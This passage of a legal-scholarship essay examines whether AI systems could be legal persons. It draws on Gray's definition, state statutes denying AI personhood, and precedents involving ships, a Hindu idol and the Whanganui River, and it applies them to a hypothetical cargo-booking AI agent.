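Liebman calls it inconsistent to require animals to bear duties while treating infants as persons. Comparing species rather than individuals removes the inconsistency, but it makes an infant a person because of what other human beings can do. Personhood then depends mostly on membership of the species and little on the capacity for duties. The majority more or less accepted this when it said that *habeas corpus* protects human beings "because they are humans".

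### An AI that obeys the law but has no money

An AI is hard to place in this dispute because it may be good at following duties but hard to hold liable when it breaches them. For example, an AI agent that books cargo for a shipping company might keep customers' data private and respect every contract, then one day send a refrigerated load to the wrong port and cost a customer $200,000. A court could order the agent to pay the customer, but the agent would have no assets to pay with.

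Under the rule in *Lavery*, the AI does better than Tommy, because it can understand a duty and act on it. But the court also spoke of being held accountable, and the customer's lawyer will say that someone who can't pay isn't accountable. A human with no money is still a person, but can earn wages and pay later. The AI can't if the law doesn't let it own anything. As Liebman notes, duties for AI would probably have to come with a right to own property. So the AI would fail the test partly because nobody had given it a right, which is Banteka's circle again. A legislature could break the circle by letting the AI hold a fund or by requiring insurance, as Solum suggested for his AI trustee.

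*Breheny* would be harder to satisfy if the AI sought release from its owner, because the AI isn't human and insurance wouldn't change that. For a more ordinary right, such as enforcing a contract, the words "often connected" leave a court some discretion. The AI's lawyer could compare the AI to a corporation, which also bears duties. But the majority described corporations as constructs through which human beings act, which doesn't obviously fit an AI that acts for itself.

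If rights without duties are enough, as Gray and Wise hold, the AI can be a person even though it has no money. It could be the beneficiary of a fund for its own maintenance and owe nothing. According to Gray's remark, it could also be a person with only duties. That would do little for the customer, who would have a judgment against a defendant with no money while the shipping company blamed the AI. Martin's series calls a similar problem the "enforcement gap", in which a person can claim rights but nobody can enforce its duties.

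Gray doubted that duties were any use to things that couldn't understand them. That doubt largely doesn't apply to an AI that can follow the law. But a duty to pay damages is also meant to compensate the victim, which depends more on whether the party held liable has money than on whether it understood the rule. Orts's proposal of strict liability for producers and users therefore seems the better answer for an AI with no assets. The law could adopt this proposal without making the AI a person, and could still make it one for some other purpose.

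### Statutes that deny personhood

If the law can make anything a person, it can also deny personhood. In 2022, Idaho became the first American state to rule out personhood for AI, along with "environmental elements", non-human animals and inanimate objects. In the legislative hearings, which Liebman has reviewed, the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of an orangutan with personhood and a brothel in Texas staffed by robots with workers' rights, though she said nobody was pressing such claims in Idaho. Her first draft excluded all "animals" and "inanimate objects", which might have covered human beings and companies. She soon added the word "nonhuman" and a clause protecting corporations.

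Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that includes AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects. Its statute forbids courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature to grant personhood to anything on the list or recognise it as a person. Walt Brooks, who sponsored the statute, said it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being", but corporations are still legal persons in Utah. The Nonhuman Rights Project sued in January 2025, arguing partly that the statute violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the statute was constitutional.

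Liebman argues that these statutes conflict with the orthodox theory, under which a person need not be human. The conflict seems to come mostly from what the sponsors said. If law alone confers personhood, a legislature can withhold it from AI and leave it with corporations, for good reasons or bad ones. Michael Kennedy, a Utah senator, thought the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake rights without making it a person. This raises a deeper difficulty, because it is impossible on Gray's definition, under which a lake with rights is a person whatever it is called in the statute. Utah's statute defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or other person, so it may forbid granting those rights as well as the name. It is less clear whether it forbids granting a single right.

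Other states have since taken up the idea. Tennessee's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) changes the definition of "person" in the state's code to exclude AI, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine", while keeping corporations. It became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy (2025). It is narrower than Utah's measure because it governs how judges read a word and doesn't prevent a later statute from giving an AI particular rights. North Dakota did something similar in 2023, when legislators removed a ban on AI personhood from a bill and passed a general definition of "person" instead.

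In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill against AI personhood. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said it would stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. The bill didn't become law, but in June Maynard told HPPR that he might bring back some of his AI proposals (*Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). In Ohio, *House Bill 469* was still in a House committee in April 2026. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), the bill would bar AI from owning property, marrying, leading a business or bearing liability, and would hold users responsible instead. Under that bill, the cargo agent could not have money or a duty to pay.

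The Ohio bill also declares AI systems "nonsentient". A legislature can settle by statute whether an AI is a legal person, but not whether it feels anything. Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, criticises such certainty in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). He counts at least nine states with laws or bills of this kind and objects that none has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He suggests making legislators renew such a law after ten years, or reconsider it if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed. Rost goes too far in saying that these laws close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them. But legislators seldom revisit a statute unless they have to, and an expiry date would force them to.

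## Whether Gray's examples were really persons, and what follows for AI

Anyone who argues from Gray's list to AI assumes that the ships, gods and temples on it were legal persons. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, dispute this for most of the non-human examples. They cite Gray's pages on inanimate things, but only for the history of the distinction between persons and objects. They think courts have nearly always treated inanimate things as objects, even when a lawsuit named one as the defendant.

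### Ships and casks of wine

The defendant in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) was the wine. In 1941 a federal court in New York heard a case against eleven and a quarter dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Nobody thought the powders had broken a duty. Alexander and colleagues argue that a proceeding *in rem*, whether against wine or a ship, gives the court power over absent owners without making the thing a person.

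This seems right about the wine, but the law of ships has gone further. Suppose a trading company hires a ship, and the company's agent signs a bill of lading, which records the cargo and the terms for carrying it. The shipowner never signs. Martin Davies writes in *In Defense of Unpopular Virtues* that admiralty law assumes a ship ratifies the bill when it finishes loading the cargo. If the coffee on board arrives soaked, its owner may therefore have a claim against the ship under a contract that the shipowner never made. A device for reaching absent owners shouldn't produce a claim where the owner has broken no contract. Davies defends the doctrine but acknowledges that results like this have drawn strong criticism.

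American judges also described ships as persons. *The Ship, the Slave, the Legal Person* (2022) recounts that Chief Justice John Marshall and Justice Joseph Story held that a ship could make contracts and suffer punishment. Both judges also heard cases that raised the question of whether enslaved people were persons or property. In *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902), the Supreme Court said that a ship acquires "a personality of her own" when it is launched.

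The ship fits Gray's definition of a person much better than the wine does, because courts gave it obligations separate from its owner's. It is still a limited precedent for AI, because the owner bears the loss when a court sells the ship. The example therefore supports letting people sue an AI only where somebody has put valuable property at risk.

### Fictional persons and persons in their own right

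Alexander and colleagues divide legal persons into two kinds. The first is fictional persons, such as companies, which exist because the law creates them. "Fictional" comes from the Latin for "to make" and doesn't imply that a company is imaginary, so the term means something different from "legal fiction" in Gray's sense. Lawmakers give a company whatever rights are useful and can take them back. A court can dissolve the company, or disregard it and hold its owners liable.

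Human beings are persons of the other kind. They exist whether or not the law recognises them, and recognition gives them a legal identity, usually through a birth certificate. That identity comes with rights that a government may not withdraw for convenience, such as freedom from slavery. The two kinds are mutually exclusive, so lawmakers couldn't give an AI the kind of personhood a company has and later convert it to the human kind.

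The paper illustrates the difference with a hypothetical grandfather who runs an art supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather. Likewise, a company set up to hold rights on behalf of an AI would be separate from the AI, which would remain an object. But the grandfather can run his company, whereas an object has no legal power to run anything.

Alexander and colleagues would keep treating the AI systems of 2025, including chatbots, as objects, because treating them as persons would cause more legal confusion than it removed. They tentatively favour legal identity for some future systems that closely resemble human beings. A government might issue these systems an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. They leave legislatures and courts to decide which systems qualify, though they see near-agreement that a being is a person if it is both sentient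 and able to act on moral reasons.

They base this on the coherence of the law and try not to rely on any claim that AI will be sentient. They expect people to want to marry companion robots, leave them money or free them from their owners. People can't do these things with objects, and a holding company for the robot wouldn't help, since people would want to marry the robot itself. They add that the answer to slavery was to free the slaves, not to create companies with controlling interests in them.

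Coherence alone doesn't seem to support this conclusion. A legal system that never lets anyone marry a robot is consistent, even if the rule becomes unpopular. The rule is unjust only if the robot has something at stake, which brings back the question about sentience. Legal identity would also make it harder to recall a dangerous model. The paper answers that engineers can pause an AI without ending its existence, which gives courts time to weigh its rights against public safety. A pause helps if the fault is temporary. If nobody can make the model safe, the court will have to choose between releasing it and pausing it permanently, which is hard to distinguish from ending its existence.

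### An idol and a river

Alexander and colleagues class idols and rivers as fictional persons. In their view, the legal person in these cases is really an organisation of human beings, who supply its will. One way to test this is to ask who decides for the idol or river, who benefits and who pays.

*Mullick v. Mullick*, the case Solum borrowed from Stone, concerned an idol that Mutty Lal Mullick had installed for his family to worship. His descendants took turns conducting the worship, and one of them wanted to move the idol to his own house for his turn. The case reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for India. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick v. Pradyumna Kumar Mullick And Anr*, Lord Shaw (1925) held that a Hindu idol was a juristic entity that could sue and be sued. The person in charge of it, the *shebait*, looked after its interests with powers like those of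 someone managing an infant heir's estate. The court refused to treat the idol as movable property. It said that the idol's will about where it should stand, as expressed by its guardian, had to be respected, and it wanted a disinterested person to represent the idol in the lawsuit.

This is almost exactly Gray's account of a god's rights, including the comparison with an infant. The *shebait* makes the decisions, or someone the court appoints does if the family is quarrelling. The worshippers benefit, and so does the god, if it exists. The money comes from property the family has set aside for the worship.

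The river is the Whanganui in New Zealand. Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* settled historical claims by Māori tribes, or *iwi*, against the Crown. It declares that Te Awa Tupua, the river as a living whole "from the mountains to the sea", is a legal person. Two people hold an office that acts in the river's name, and they must act in the river's interests. The *iwi* with interests in the river nominate one of them, and a government minister nominates the other.

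The Act benefits both the river and the people around it, since it defines "health and well-being" to include social, cultural and economic health. Community Law's *legal personality for maunga awa and other natural features of the land*, a guide to New Zealand law, says such measures are meant to let *iwi* protect their ancestors. The river's rights also have limits. Unless the Act says otherwise, it leaves existing private property rights alone and creates no new rights to the water.

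The state provided the money. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* lists an $80 million settlement, $1 million for the legal framework and a $30 million fund for the river's health. The office is generally responsible for the river's debts, and the two officeholders don't have to pay them personally as long as they have acted in good faith and within their powers.

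Human beings make the decisions and supply the money in both cases, which supports Alexander and colleagues. But they also argue that the river itself can't be the legal person, because lawmakers can create or abolish a legal person but not a river. This doesn't follow on Gray's definition. If Parliament repealed the Act, the river would stop being a legal person but still exist, just as a judge who retires stops being a judge but goes on living. They reply that being a person isn't a role like being a judge, because only a person can hold such a role. That may be true of persons in their own right, but Gray asked only who has rights and duties in law. The Act transfers the Crown's parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua, not to the two officeholders.

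The paper distinguishes persons in their own right from those who are persons "only through the will and agency of others". The comparison with an infant raises a further difficulty for this distinction, because a baby depends on other people's will as much as an idol does, yet belongs in the first group. The difference must be that a baby's life can go well or badly for the baby. If so, having interests of its own is enough to put a being in the first group, even if it can't decide anything.

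A legislature could copy either arrangement for an AI by appointing someone to speak for it and giving it a fund, but neither is a precedent for letting an AI represent itself.

### Objects that lawmakers protected for their own sake

In *Law's Shifting Circles* (2026), the legal scholar Ela Leshem argues that English and American law long gave moral status to things that were neither human nor sentient. Her evidence comes from statutes, judgments and politicians' speeches rather than from Gray's list. Well into the nineteenth century, nearly every American state punished blasphemy, and lawmakers defended these laws as partly for God's sake. Under a 1976 federal statute, the flag "is itself considered a living thing". Laws against abusing corpses apply even if the dead person had agreed to the abuse.

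Leshem calls objects of this sort "epipersons" when lawmakers or judges personify them. They get their status from God, the nation or a human being, and the law protects their dignity without assuming that they feel anything. People can own them but can't do whatever they like with them.

Some AI could end up in the same position. Leshem imagines a robot that looks human and screams when somebody attacks it. A legislature might ban torturing it even though it feels no pain, while still letting its maker delete it. Leshem limits the proposal to AI that isn't sentient, and treats it as a direction the law might take, whether or not that would be good.

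This only partly answers Alexander and colleagues, who already accept that the law can protect an animal's welfare while treating the animal as an object. Leshem extends the point to things that have no welfare, but he is writing about moral status, which he says is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood. On Gray's theory, a ban on abusing corpses gives a corpse no rights, just as a cruelty statute gives none to a horse. The history is a stronger objection to their claim that mixed categories make the law incoherent. Their main example is slavery, which did lead to contradictions and war, but American law has treated flags and corpses as more than ordinary property without much trouble. These are easier cases, though, partly because no one has needed to decide whether a flag can sign a contract.

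The disagreement is more direct on ships. Leshem (2026), in *Normative Transplants*, argues that nineteenth-century American judges took the idea of the ship as a person from literature and culture, where people had long personified ships. On this account, calling the ship's legal personality "fictional" is partly a judgement about how the law ought to see it. The idea's cultural origin helps explain why judges found it natural, but it doesn't show that a ship has interests. Likewise, people's habit of talking to chatbots as if they were persons doesn't show that chatbots have interests.

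### Kurki's objection to Gray's definition

Alexander and colleagues mostly deny that the things on Gray's list had rights and duties of their own. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, objects instead that a being can have rights without being a legal person. His 2023 book *Legal Personhood* describes several versions of the orthodox view but doesn't name Gray when discussing them. Gray's definition belongs to the version in which any right or duty makes its holder a person, because he says that having only rights or only duties is enough.

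Whether Kurki is correct depends on what it means to have a right. According to the "interest theory", someone has a right if another person's duty serves their interests. A law against beating horses serves the horse's interest in avoiding pain, so on this theory the horse has a right. A foetus can also have rights if it has interests that the law protects. Lawyers don't usually regard horses or foetuses as legal persons. If having any right were enough to make something a legal person, they would be wrong about the animals that cruelty statutes protect.

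Under the rival "will theory", having a right means being able to make a legally enforceable choice about someone else's duty, such as whether to demand payment of a debt or forgive it. A horse can't do that. Gray's position is close to this theory, since he held that any right under a cruelty statute belongs to the human beings who enforce it. He could therefore reject Kurki's objection while still giving rights to infants, by counting a guardian's choice as theirs. The objection is much stronger against anyone who accepts Gray's definition but thinks cruelty laws give rights to animals.

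Kurki's alternative, the "bundle theory", treats personhood as a cluster of legal positions, none of which is enough by itself. Some are passive, such as protection of one's life and freedom from being owned. Others are active, such as the ability to make contracts and legal responsibility for wrongs. An adult of sound mind normally has both kinds, while an infant has only the passive ones.

An AI could have the opposite legal position from an infant. A legislature might let the cargo agent from the earlier example sign contracts and pay damages from a fund, while the shipping company still owned it and could delete it at any time. The agent would plainly be a person on Gray's definition. On Kurki's, it would have a good part of the active side of personhood but little of the passive side, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about what to call it. That vagueness makes Kurki's theory harder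 for a judge to use when applying a statute that contains the word "person". But the theory makes it easier to see what a law giving the agent these powers would leave out. Under it, a legislature can also grant a single right without creating a person, as a Utah senator wanted to do for the Great Salt Lake, if a lake can have rights at all.

### Whether an AI agent has a will of its own

Nearly everything on Gray's list except the normal adult needs someone else to make any decisions for it. An AI agent may be different. Suppose one of the shipping company's customers hasn't paid. A simple program that sends a demand 30 days after the due date is carrying out a decision that the manager made when setting it up. A more capable agent reads the customer's messages, works out that the customer is short of cash, and offers payment by instalments instead of recommending a lawsuit, though no human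 at the company has thought about this customer.

The company's power to choose the agent's goals and overrule it does not show that the agent has no will, since companies have the same power over employees. It is harder to identify what made the decision. Alexander and colleagues point out that a single AI system may run on servers in several cities, and that developers keep changing it. A guardian's decision belongs to one particular child, but it may be unclear whether last month's agent and this month's are the same. A registration system could settle this for legal purposes, as registers do for companies.

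The agent that offers instalments seems to have a will in Gray's sense, which doesn't require consciousness. The program that sends demands has none.

If a court agreed that an AI agent had a will, the law could treat the agent as a person without any fiction about who had made its decisions, and the agent could sue in its own name without a guardian. But having a will wouldn't make it a person. Alexander and colleagues recount that Roman law recognized that slaves had wills and still classed them as property. Roman masters let slaves run businesses for them, but under early law nobody could sue the slave, which caused problems for masters who wanted to stay out of the business. A company that hands its invoices to an AI agent is in a rather similar position.

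An agent of this kind would also fit badly into their two kinds of person. It wouldn't need to borrow a human being's will, as a company does, and if it felt nothing, it would fall outside the near-agreement about sentient moral agents. They would leave it as an object in law, which is reasonable while a solvent company is answerable for it. Their argument that an AI couldn't control a company of its own is weaker, because it depends on the AI having that legal status, which a legislature could change.

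If a court decided that the agent had no will, a human guardian would have to make decisions for it, as for the idol. If the shipping company were the guardian, the agent's rights would in practice be the company's. A court could instead appoint someone disinterested, as the Privy Council wanted for the idol, though that is a lot of effort for a program that collects unpaid bills.

The law attributes a guardian's decisions to the ward, but at present it tends to attribute an AI agent's decisions to the person or company using it. When an AI agent makes an offer to a customer, the law treats the agent as an object and the offer as the company's own. The company then has to honour a decision that none of its staff made.

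### Personhood as a tool and personhood as something owed

Even if an agent has a will, a legislature still needs a reason to make it a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, distinguishes two kinds of reason. The first is practical, since personhood could provide someone to hold liable when an AI causes harm or to own what an AI invents. The second is that an AI sufficiently like a human being would be entitled to the status. The paper mainly compares AI with corporations rather than with Gray's list. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI a person, but that these arguments don't show that they should.

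A practical proposal of this sort came from a 2017 European Parliament resolution, which suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. In an open letter the next year, 285 political leaders, researchers and other experts objected, partly because machines lack free will and self-awareness. That is a good answer to someone who thinks robots deserve rights, but a poor one to a proposal about compensation, since a company has no self-awareness either. Orts's proposal of strict liability is a better answer because it needs no new kind of person.

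Some proposals don't belong wholly to either sort. Alexander and colleagues describe a pilot by Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who offered the AI model Claude incentives to cooperate with safety work and donated to a charity of its choice. If Claude could own money, such promises might be easier to keep. The arrangement would be meant to protect humans, but it would work only if the AI had preferences that the money could satisfy.

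Gray's test of will has little bearing on either of Chesterman's reasons. Compensation depends on money, as the cargo agent showed. If personhood is something owed to the AI, the AI must have interests for the law to protect. An agent could run a company's accounts for years without having any interests of its own. A being that could suffer might also need protection even if it could decide nothing for itself.
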